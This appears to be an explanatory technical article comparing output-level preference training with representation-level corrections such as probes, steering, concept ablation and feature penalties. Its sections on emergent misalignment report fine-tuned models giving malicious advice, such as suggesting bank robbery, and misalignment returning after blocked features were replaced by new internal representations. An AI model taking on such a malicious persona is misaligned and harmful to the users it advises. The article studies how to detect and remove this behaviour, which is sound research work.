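# Correcting a model's answers or correcting its perception: output-level feedback and representation-level training

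## What feedback on answers measures, and what it leaves unmeasured

Developers train a neural network by adjusting its weights, the stored numbers that determine how it computes, until its outputs score better on some measure. For a chatbot, the first measure is how well the network predicts the next piece of text in a very large collection. In the later stages, called post-training, developers mostly score whole answers. People compare two answers and pick the better one, or a program checks whether the final result is right. Both methods are output-level feedback, a training signal that depends only on what the model produces. Representation-level correction instead works with the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and answer.

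The same wrong answer can have several causes. A model that gives the wrong total for a photographed bill may have misread a digit, read it correctly but left it out of the sum, or added incorrectly. A score on the answer shows that the total was wrong, but not why. Researchers have looked for the cause inside models ranging from image classifiers to language-model agents, and have tried to fix it there. The evidence on whether this works better than further scoring of answers varies a good deal from case to case.

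### From input to answer

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from other positions in the text, a small network called the multilayer perceptron transforms what each position holds, and the layer adds the results to the vector already there. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) studies GPT2-medium, a small, old model with 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers. After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with an entry for every token in its vocabulary, converts the results into probabilities and samples one token. It adds that token to the text and runs again until the answer is complete.

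Models that accept pictures also have an image encoder, which cuts the picture into patches and turns them into vectors that the language model processes alongside the words. A model's weights stay fixed while it answers, but its activations change with each input. A representation is a pattern of activations that carries information about the input or the situation, such as the fact that the third bar in a chart is the tallest. These patterns form during training without anyone designing them, so researchers have to find them afterwards.

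### RLHF, DPO and GRPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began with robots and video games. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. They then fitted a reward model, a second network that assigns a number to behaviour, so that its numbers would predict the contractors' choices. In the notation now usual for language models, where $x$ is a prompt and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two responses, the assumption behind the fit is

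$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big).$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$, $r$ is the reward, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and the choice becomes more predictable as the gap between the rewards grows.

OpenAI applied the method to its GPT-3 models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors wrote example responses, on which OpenAI first fine-tuned the model, and then ranked between four and nine model responses to each prompt, which supplied the comparisons for a reward model. In the last step a reinforcement-learning algorithm updated the language model, or policy, to maximise

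$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this step. The KL term measures how far $\pi_\theta$ has drifted from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that drift is penalized. Without the penalty, the policy tends to find odd responses that the reward model overrates. OpenAI's full version could also mix in some ordinary text prediction to preserve skills that the procedure would otherwise erode. The comparisons are noisy, since the contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

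Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived from the same objective, does without a separate reward model. It takes pairs in which people preferred response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(s_w - s_l)\big)\big], \qquad s_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x).$$

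The quantity $s_w$ compares how probable the preferred response is now with how probable it was under the frozen copy, and $s_l$ does the same for the rejected one. The loss falls when the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. A pair the model still orders wrongly gets a larger weight in the update than one it already orders correctly. The loss uses only the text of the two responses, their probabilities and the verdict on which is better. If both responses misread a picture in the same way and one is better written, training on the pair teaches the model about writing but does not directly penalize the misreading.

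For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, developers can replace human preference with an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. The Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced a widely used algorithm for this, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model samples a group of $G$ answers to one question, each answer $i$ receives a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm computes an advantage

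$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The update makes an answer's tokens more probable if the answer scores above the group average (a positive advantage) and less probable if it scores below (a negative advantage). Limits on the size of each step and another KL penalty keep training stable. DeepSeek sampled 64 answers per question and scored them with a reward model. In many later set-ups, including the one in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), a program gives 1 to an answer equivalent to the reference answer and 0 to anything else.

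With an outcome reward, GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this as treating the whole completion as a single action and broadcasting its reward to all the tokens. *DeepSeekMath* also tried process supervision, in which a reward model scores each written step, and found that this outperformed rewarding the whole answer. This feedback is finer but still based on text, so it can penalize a misreading only if the model writes it out.

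### Three sources of a wrong answer

A model may give a wrong answer because it misread the input. For example, someone photographs a medicine label that reads "0.5 mg" and asks for the dose. The system shrinks the picture before encoding it, which erases the decimal point, so the model's activations represent the dose as "5 mg". This is a misperception, meaning an internal state that omits or misstates a fact the right answer depends on. Later reasoning cannot recover the decimal point, though the model might still guess the right dose.

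In a readout failure, the model's representation contains a fact, but the fact does not affect the answer. For example, suppose a user mentions a nut allergy and asks for a cake recipe twenty messages later. The model's activations still encode the allergy at that point, but the recipe includes ground almonds.

A downstream error arises after the model has registered the fact and started to use it. A model asked how long a train takes if it leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 11:10 may register both times correctly and still give the wrong answer. It might subtract badly, or the user might add "that's two hours, right?" and the model's learned tendency to go along with users might outweigh the correct result.

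The text of these answers would not show which fault produced which answer. If the allergy had dropped out of the activations by the twentieth message, including almonds would be the result of a misperception, but the recipe would look the same. The boundaries between the faults are also unclear. An image encoder may capture a detail that the language model's first few layers then lose, and whether that counts as a failure to perceive the detail or a failure to use it depends on where one decides that perception ends.

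OpenAI's 2022 work had the same limit. Its contractors ticked boxes for faults such as hallucination or failure to follow the instruction, which describe what is wrong with a text but not what caused it. Assessing honesty requires comparing an output with what the model internally takes to be true. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* concedes that "we can't infer its beliefs" and measures the truthfulness of statements instead. Rafailov and colleagues wanted preference training to select good behaviour from a model's wide stock of knowledge. In their example, a model should be aware of a misconception that half of all people hold, but should not assert it in half of its answers. On this account, preference training is for cases where the model already contains the right information, so it suits readout failures and downstream errors better than misperception.

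The person giving feedback can also misperceive. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a case from the project of Christiano and colleagues in which a robot hand moved between the camera and an object, so that the hand only appeared to be grasping the object. The evaluator's misperception led to a wrong reward. Here, misperception means a fault in the model's own internal state, which can occur even when every reward is accurate.

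### One reward for two skills

A small example shows how an outcome reward handles answers with different kinds of mistakes. A model is given a photograph of a café menu and asked what two coffees and a cake cost. Coffee is €3 and cake is €5, so the right total is €11. The model samples eight answers. Four misread the price of coffee as €8, and four leave the second coffee out of the sum. These groups overlap, and two answers make neither mistake.

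| Price of coffee | Sum | Number of answers | Total given | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | 2 | €11 | 1 | +1.73 |
| correct | wrong | 2 | €8 | 0 | −0.58 |
| misread | correct | 2 | €21 | 0 | −0.58 |
| misread | wrong | 2 | €13 | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. The two successful answers therefore get an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and the other six get (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. An answer with the right price and a wrong sum gets the same −0.58 as an answer with a misread price and a correct sum. Since the advantage applies to every token, the update also lowers the probability of the accurate words "coffee costs €3" wherever a wrong sum follows them.

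*CPPO* (Rezaei, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) criticises training vision-language models on final answers because such rewards do not separate perception errors from reasoning errors, and because penalising all tokens together makes the best policy hard to reach. The criticism is correct about any single answer, but the rewards across the group still carry information about perception. The four answers with the right price have an average advantage of (1.73 + 1.73 − 0.58 − 0.58)/4 = +0.58, and the four with the misread price average −0.58. On balance, the update makes "€3" more probable and "€8" less probable. The same calculation for the sum gives the same averages. An outcome reward therefore does teach perception, but through a statistical association that takes many samples to distinguish from noise.

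The association is stronger the more often a misreading makes the model miss the reward. Suppose the question is multiple choice and one of the answers with a misread price reaches €11 by luck. Three answers now earn the reward, and the averages shrink from ±0.58 to ±0.26. If the model can answer without looking at the picture at all, the reward carries no information about perception.

The association also requires the answers to vary. If all eight misread the price and none is right by luck, every reward and every advantage is 0, and the question contributes only the KL penalty to training. This is a realistic worry for misperception in particular, because the eight answers normally start from the same encoding of the same photograph and differ only in the words the model samples afterwards. Sampling will produce both prices if the encoding leaves both plausible, and the reward can then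 favour the right one, but if the encoding has lost the digit, more samples mostly give more guesses. DeepSeek's results point in a similar direction, though they are for mathematics in text and a single 7-billion-parameter model. *DeepSeekMath* reports that reinforcement learning made the majority vote over several sampled answers more accurate but did not improve the chance that at least one of them was right. Training had made good answers more frequent among those the model could already produce.

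None of this confines output-level training to the last step of the computation. Backpropagation, the procedure that determines how to change each weight, works backwards from the loss through the whole network. For the weights $W_k$ of layer $k$, with activations $h_k$ and output $y$,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_k} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_k}\,\frac{\partial h_k}{\partial W_k}.$$

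The gradient of an error measured on the answer can be non-zero for early layers as well as late ones, so training on answers can change how the network encodes its input. Developers sometimes freeze the image encoder, and then only the layers after it can adapt. Lee and colleagues found that DPO had changed every parameter of their model, each by a tiny amount. "Output-level" therefore describes where developers measure the error, not which weights change. Rezaei and colleagues found that GRPO on final answers alone raised a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model's average score on seven visual benchmarks from 28.8 to 37.8. The average score does not show how much of that gain came from better perception and how much from better reasoning, which would have to be measured separately.

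### Probes and interventions

To find out which fault produced an error, researchers need evidence about the activations. They usually start with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations without changing the model. Lee and colleagues ran GPT2-medium on comments that people had labelled toxic or harmless, averaged the last-layer vectors over each comment, and trained a linear probe on the averages. The probe correctly classified 94% of the comments it had not trained on, so the activations contain information about toxicity that a weighted sum can extract.

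A probe's success does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Suppose a toy network has two activations, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the output $3a_1 + 0 \cdot a_2$. If $a_2$ records whether a photograph shows a dog, a probe will detect dogs perfectly, but changing $a_2$ does not change the output. Large networks carry a lot of incidental information like this, and a probe uses whatever predicts its labels, including features that merely accompany the property of interest. A linear probe's failure is also weak evidence that the information is absent, because the network may store it in a form that no weighted sum recovers.

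A causal intervention addresses the question of use. The researcher changes the activations while the model runs and watches what happens to the output. The change may consist in deleting a component, in copying activations over from a run on a different input, or in steering, which means adding a multiple of some direction $v$:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v.$$

Lee and colleagues steered the model by subtracting their probe's direction from the last layer while it continued 1,199 prompts known to elicit abuse. The average toxicity score of the continuations fell from 0.453 to 0.245, and the model became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. This shows that the direction affects what the model writes, but not that the model had recognised the prompts as toxic and acted on that recognition. The direction also lines up with the vocabulary entries for swear words, so subtracting it just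 before the model picks a word makes those words less probable more or less directly. When $\alpha$ is large, interventions can also push activations into states that no real input produces, and the behaviour that follows may be an artefact.

A convincing case for a readout failure needs both a probe and an intervention. The probe should find the correct fact in the activations on inputs where the model answers wrongly, and strengthening that fact inside the model should then correct the answer. A probe result alone is not enough because later layers may be unable to use the fact, while an intervention alone may have supplied a fact that the model lacked.

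Developers can also use the same tools for correction, and there are three different ways to use a model's internals for this. The first is to make a probe's reading part of the reward in an algorithm such as GRPO, so that the update makes answers with good readings more probable. The reading adds only one number per answer or per passage, so the credit is no finer than the reward scheme allows. Training may also shift the activations until the probe gives good readings even though the answers are no better.

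Developers can also apply a loss directly to a model's internal activations. To stop an irrelevant remark in a prompt from altering the model's answer, they can add the term $\lambda \lVert h(x') - h(x) \rVert^2$, where $h(x)$ is the activations on the clean prompt and $h(x')$ is those on the prompt with the remark. This penalises the difference at the layer where it occurs, whether or not it would have changed the answer. The method assumes that the clean activations are the right ones to copy. If the model misperceives the clean prompt, the loss will train it to misperceive the prompt with the remark in the same way.

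Direct editing involves no training. Steering doesn't change the weights and acts only while it is applied, so it is easy to reverse and test. Steering needs a direction that means the same thing across many inputs, and a strength that corrects the error without damaging the model's other behavior.

A perception reward, which rewards the model for describing the input accurately, requires no access to activations. The model writes down what the menu shows, and developers score that description separately from the total. In the eight-answer example, this would distinguish the misread price from the forgotten coffee. It is still output-level feedback as defined here, so it can miss a model that writes an accurate description and then computes its answer from something else.

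## Shortcut features: models that are right for the wrong reason

The source of an error is easier to find in an image classifier with only two possible answers. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduces a dataset for this purpose, called Waterbirds, which combines photographs of birds with photographs of landscapes. The classifier has to decide whether each bird is a waterbird or a landbird. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. The background is therefore a shortcut feature, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about.

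### Why training accuracy hides the fault

A classifier that used only the background would get 95% of the training images right. The network that Sagawa and colleagues trained got 100% right, including those where the background was misleading. On new images, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was only 60.0%.

Average accuracy hides this because the exceptions are rare. Waterbirds on land make up only 56 of the 4,795 training images, and the average weights each combination of bird and background by its share of the training data. A classifier that gets 40% of the waterbirds on land wrong therefore loses only about half a percentage point. A perfect training score also hides the fault, because a large network can memorize those 56 images without learning a rule that works on new ones. Once the network labels them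 correctly with near certainty, their loss is close to zero and they hardly change the weights.

More labels of the same kind add more exceptions, but the background still predicts the right answer for 95% of the new images. Sagawa and colleagues found the same fault in a classifier trained to predict hair colour on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where the shortcut is gender. CelebA has 162,770 training images, 34 times as many as Waterbirds, and 1,387 of them show blond men. With standard training, accuracy was 94.8% on average and 41.1% on the worst group. The task is different, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size, but the larger dataset clearly didn't prevent the fault.

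Sagawa and colleagues' own remedy, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), changes which errors count. If $L_g$ is the average loss in group $g$, training looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta).$$

With ordinary settings, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 76.9% but did nothing on CelebA, since a network that fits every training image has almost no loss in any group. When training stopped early, before the network could fit every image, worst-group accuracy reached 86.0% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA. Group DRO is output-level feedback because the loss depends only on the predicted labels. It also needs someone to record which group each training image belongs to.

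### Penalising sensitivity to marked pixels

Two years earlier, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, had tried to control what a prediction depends on. A person marks the parts of each input that should not matter, and the loss penalises the network for being sensitive to them:

$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2 .$$

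The first term is the ordinary classification loss. For image $n$, $y_{nk}$ is 1 if $k$ is the correct class and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability the network assigns to class $k$. In the second term, $A_{nd}$ is 1 if someone has marked pixel $d$ of image $n$ as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the log-probabilities would change if that pixel became slightly brighter, so the term grows when marked pixels influence the prediction, while unmarked pixels add nothing to it. The last term keeps the weights $\theta_i$ small.

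Ross and colleagues tested this on Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The square's shade encodes the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. A small network was 99.6% accurate in training but only 55% accurate in testing, compared with 96% for the same network on ordinary digits. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy returned to the level for ordinary digits. They also combined iris flower measurements with unrelated breast cancer measurements, so that either set predicted the label. An unpenalised network's accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when the iris measurements were missing, while a penalised network was about equally accurate with and without them.

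The penalty has to be strong enough to have an effect, but its strength can't be chosen by accuracy on held-out data if those data contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend choosing $\lambda_1$ so that the first two terms of the loss are about the same size. The evidence comes from small networks trained on data in which the researchers planted the shortcuts. Marking a square in a corner is easy, but on Waterbirds someone would have to separate each bird from its background. The penalty also constrains how the output depends on the input, so its success does not show what the network represents in its intermediate layers.

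### Retraining only the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested whether networks that rely on the background have also learned to recognise birds. They trained one network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. Its accuracy on the worst group of ordinary test images was 38.4%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, its worst-group accuracy rose to 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey.

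The network could evidently tell the birds apart, but it gave more weight to the background. A classifier's last layer computes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers extract. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore kept the earlier layers fixed and replaced the last layer with a new one, fitted on a small dataset in which all groups were equally common. They compared this method with others on four datasets: Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In MultiNLI, a model judges whether one sentence contradicts another, and negation words are the shortcut. In CivilComments, a model detects toxic comments and can be misled by mentions of particular groups of people.

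| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Whole network, balanced subset | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | – |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |

The new last layer is both a probe and an intervention. It shows that the features contain the right information, and it corrects the answers by using that information, so this is a well-supported case of readout failure. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.1% to 94.2% because the background helps on typical images.

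The table also shows that much of the gain comes from the balanced data. Training the whole network on a balanced subset raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 89.1% without treating any layer separately. The new last layer also learns from labels, so the experiment locates the fault inside the network but does not show that fixing it requires a training signal based on the network's internal representations.

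A model does not always already have the right features. Kirichenko and colleagues made images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. When the digit predicted the vehicle perfectly in training, a new last layer could not reliably identify the vehicle. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, tend to classify objects by texture when texture and shape conflict. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures raised the share of decisions that followed shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%.

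*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) applied the method to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign cases show a coloured patch on the skin, and no malignant case does. Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but lowered it on benign lesions without a patch from 94.3% to 77.7%. Those benign lesions then became the worst group, so worst-group accuracy improved by 13 points rather than 21.

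Le and colleagues also looked at which image regions activated individual units. Some units responded to the patch when an image contained one and to the lesion when it did not. Changing the weight on such a unit scales both responses, so it cannot keep one and drop the other. This evidence comes from visual inspection of a single dataset, and the researchers warn against generalising from it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports a different failure, in which last-layer retraining loses much of its accuracy on coloured digits if the make-up of the minority group differs between training and test.

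### Emergent misalignment as a shortcut

Language models can also learn more from their training data than the task requires. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws and found that the model then gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects, which they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect by training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect when a grader rewarded inaccurate answers, so a single score per answer is enough to cause it.

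Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, explain this as shortcut learning. Every example in the code dataset contains a security flaw, and every example also reads like the work of someone hiding it. Training cannot tell the flaw from the malicious persona because the two always occur together. If $p$ stands for the persona in which a model might answer prompt $x$, the probability of response $y$ is

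$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_p P(y\mid x,p)\,P(p\mid x).$$

On this account, fine-tuning makes the malicious persona more likely for prompts in general, and the persona then shapes answers about money or politics. In a control experiment that supports this explanation, Betley and colleagues presented the insecure code as teaching material. The model still learned to write flawed code, but the misalignment did not appear.

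However, misalignment does not spread evenly across prompts. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measures how far a prompt's activations are from those of the training prompts before fine-tuning. In all twelve settings it covers, prompts farther from the training prompts produced misaligned answers less often.

Wang and colleagues found features inside GPT-4o that correspond to such personas. They used a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared the features' average activity on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, then steered the model with the 1,000 most promising features. One of the ten features with the strongest effects corresponds to a toxic persona. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models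 suppressed them, so the feature has a causal effect, although other features contribute too.

### Concept ablation fine-tuning

In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025), Casademunt and colleagues tried to prevent this kind of generalisation during training. In concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), developers first look for directions in the model's activations that represent the unwanted concept. One version uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and another uses a sparse autoencoder. Both need labels for the concept so that developers know which directions to remove.

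The developers then fine-tune the model on the original data while removing those directions from its activations. For a single direction $v$ of length 1, the operation on an activation vector $h$ is

$$h' = h-(v\cdot h)\,v = (I-vv^\top)\,h .$$

For example, if $h=(3,4)$ and $v=(1,0)$, the result is $(0,4)$. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient passed to earlier layers by the same matrix, so that gradient has no component along $v$ either. Training therefore cannot lower the loss by moving that layer's activations along $v$, and the model has to learn the task in some other way. Ross and colleagues' penalty discourages sensitivity to marked pixels, whereas this projection removes the loss's sensitivity to a marked internal direction at the layer where it applies.

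Gilligan-Lee and colleagues compared CAFT with their own method, GRASP, on a 32-billion-parameter coding model fine-tuned on insecure code. GRASP finds the unwanted direction without labels and acts on weight gradients instead of activations. The misalignment figures exclude incoherent answers, and the task score is the share of code completions that contain a flaw, since the model was trained to produce flawed code.

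| Method | Misaligned answers (%) | Task score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0 | 93.9 |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5 | 84.8 |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | 2.4 | 87.3 |
| GRASP, three passes over the data | 0.0 | 92.3 |

CAFT with principal components removed most of the misalignment but also some of the learning. The model scored 39.9% on the task before fine-tuning, so this version of CAFT kept about 83% of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning. The autoencoder version kept about 88% but left more than half of the misalignment in place. The test has only 100 answers to each of eight prompts, so 4.0% is at most 32 answers. The misalignment rate also depends on how it is measured, since ordinary fine-tuning produced 59.1% misaligned answers when incoherent answers were included.

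Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also tried ablation while fine-tuning a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using a direction found by their own method. When the training data was bad medical advice, ablation reduced misalignment from 2.7% to 1.3%, while GRASP reduced it to 0.5%. When the data was financial advice from mostly right-leaning Reddit posts, ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of right-leaning answers on other political topics from 0.336 to 0.473. Ablation lowered this only to 0.459, while GRASP lowered it to 0.397. A labelled direction might have worked better, and the comparison comes from the developers of a competing method.

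One proposed explanation for the weak results is that a model may need the unwanted concept for legitimate parts of the task. Ablation deletes everything along the direction, including what the model learned before fine-tuning. GRASP leaves the existing content alone and only blocks updates that would make the model rely on it more.

### Misalignment that returns with more training

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used a penalty instead of a complete ablation. They first let a Llama model with 8 billion parameters become misaligned by training it on bad financial advice. They then searched for sparse-autoencoder features that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned one, and selected 20. In a new training run from the original model, they added the following term, with weight $\lambda$, to the ordinary loss:

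$$\mathcal L_{\text{block}}=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{k\in K^+}\max(0,\,z_k-z_k^{\text{base}})^2+\sum_{k\in K^-}\max(0,\,z_k^{\text{base}}-z_k)^2\Big].$$

$z_k$ is the activity of feature $k$ in the model being trained, and $z_k^{\text{base}}$ is its activity in the original model. $K^+$ contains the features that grow stronger with misalignment, and $K^-$ contains those that grow weaker. A feature adds no penalty if its activity stays at its original level or moves away from misalignment.

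The penalty cut misalignment by an average of 93% across six kinds of bad advice and flawed code. The share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the training task fell by about 4%. Penalizing random features instead worked much less well, so the effect depends on selecting the right ones.

Misalignment gradually returned when training continued for more passes over the data, even with a strong penalty. Ustaomeroglu and Qu traced it to layer 20, where they had applied the penalty, or to the layers before it, because it returned even when they froze all the later layers and disappeared when they replaced the layer-20 activations with those of the original model. They searched the same layer again and found more features that could steer the behaviour, and blocking those as well kept misalignment lower. Apparently, the model had learned another way to represent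 what the penalty had blocked. When Gilligan-Lee and colleagues used a labelled direction in their own method, misalignment similarly rose from 0.6% after one pass over the data to 3.3% after two. Results like these contribute to a dispute about whether developers should train on a model's internals at all.

Simpler methods can also reduce emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues suppressed it completely in a model trained on insecure code by fine-tuning the model further on 200 harmless examples. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) compares several methods and concludes that mixing carefully selected safety examples into the training data is best. In the same comparison, steering with directions for character traits cut misalignment by about 95%. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that their penalty on features balanced safety and task performance better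 than a KL penalty on outputs did, but they did not compare it with mixing in safety data.

Stopping training earlier may be enough in some cases. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and it appeared late in training, when the models had nearly finished learning the task. In the paper's medical experiments, early stopping avoided the spread to untruthful answers in 67% of cases. Any method that works inside the model should therefore have to do better than early stopping.

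These repairs may hide the behaviour without removing it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarises work in which three mitigations made misalignment rarer, but certain triggers, some of them harmless prompts, still produced it. It also cites Schreiber and Goldstein, who found that early stopping removed misalignment from one model but only suppressed it in another.

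### Finding the shortcut in the first place

Group DRO needs a group label for every training image, the explanation penalty needs marked pixels, last-layer retraining needs a balanced dataset, and CAFT needs labelled directions. All four require someone to know about the shortcut beforehand. This is a serious limitation, because emergent misalignment surprised researchers and nobody could have listed the malicious persona as something to remove.

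Some methods need less of this knowledge. Just Train Twice, which Kirichenko and colleagues include in their comparison, trains a network once, treats the images it gets wrong as likely exceptions, and gives them more weight in a second round. It reached 86.7% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds without group labels for the training images, but it still used group labels to choose its settings, as Kirichenko and colleagues say nearly all methods in this field do.

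Ross and colleagues proposed a search that needs no marked pixels. After training a network, they train another with a penalty for relying on the inputs the first one used most, then repeat. On Decoy MNIST, the second network ignored the grey squares well enough to match normal accuracy, but by the last round some networks were using the squares again. An expert still has to examine the networks and choose one.

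BLOCK-EM requires developers to first produce a misaligned model and recognise its behaviour as bad. They may only have to do this once for each kind of fault, since blocking the features that Ustaomeroglu and Qu found with financial advice also reduced misalignment when they fine-tuned the model on other subjects.

GRASP goes furthest in doing without prior knowledge. It fine-tunes the model normally, takes the strongest direction in the change to each weight matrix, and then starts again while blocking updates along those directions. The reasoning is that a persona pushes the weights the same way in every example, while a varied task pushes them in many different ways. Let $s$ be the average strength of the persona's push, $m$ the strength of the task's average push and $r$ the number of directions over which the task spreads. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions,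 the match between the direction found and the true one is at least

$$1-\frac{2m}{s\sqrt r}-\text{noise},$$

where 1 is a perfect match. If the persona's push is twice as strong as the task's and the task spreads over 25 directions, the middle term is 0.2. More training examples reduce the noise but not this term, so a large dataset does not help if the task is narrow or the shortcut weak.

In such a case, the strongest direction may represent the task rather than a shortcut. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose datasets that plausibly meet their assumptions, so their results do not show how often ordinary training data do. They suggest that developers inspect the directions and use their knowledge of the subject to decide whether to remove them. Developers still have to recognise the shortcut, but the method gives them candidates to examine.

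## Toxicity and political stance: what preference fine-tuning changes inside a language model

Developers had to find a direction that represents a malicious persona before they could suppress it. Preference fine-tuning doesn't require this search, because the gradient determines which weights change. Researchers have compared models before and after preference fine-tuning to see what happens to the features behind unwanted text. Much of this work builds on Lee and colleagues, whose probe could identify toxic comments from GPT2-medium's activations.

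### Toxic vectors in GPT-2

Lee and colleagues looked for the weights that make the model write abuse. They concentrated on the multilayer perceptrons, whose output in each layer is a sum over 4,096 neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i m_i v_i,\qquad m_i=\phi(k_i\cdot x).$$

Here $x$ is the vector arriving at the perceptron, and $\phi$ is an activation function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into values near zero. The key vector $k_i$ determines which inputs activate neuron $i$, and the neuron adds the value vector $v_i$, scaled by its activation $m_i$, to $x$. Both vectors are fixed weights, so only $m_i$ varies with the input.

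A value vector makes a word more probable if it points in a similar direction to that word's entry in the vocabulary. Lee and colleagues ranked the value vectors by their cosine similarity to the probe (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated) and kept the top 128. Some promote swear words, and others promote insults such as "arrogant" and "hypocritical". Subtracting one of them from the last layer lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, so these vectors affect what the model writes.

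The researchers then trained the model with DPO on 24,576 pairs of continuations, each pair starting from a sentence on Wikipedia. GPT-2 wrote the preferred continuation by choosing the most likely token at each step. It wrote the rejected one while a separate procedure pushed its activations towards the toxic side of the probe. The probe therefore helped to produce the data, but training on the finished pairs was still output-level feedback. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 21.7 to 23.3. The toxicity score fell to 0.208, lower than any of the interventions had achieved with a similar rise in perplexity.

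### An offset that avoids the toxic vectors

Training barely changed the toxic value vectors, which, like the model's other weights, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their originals. The model still contained the vectors that promote swear words, but their neurons became less active on the prompts that used to elicit abuse.

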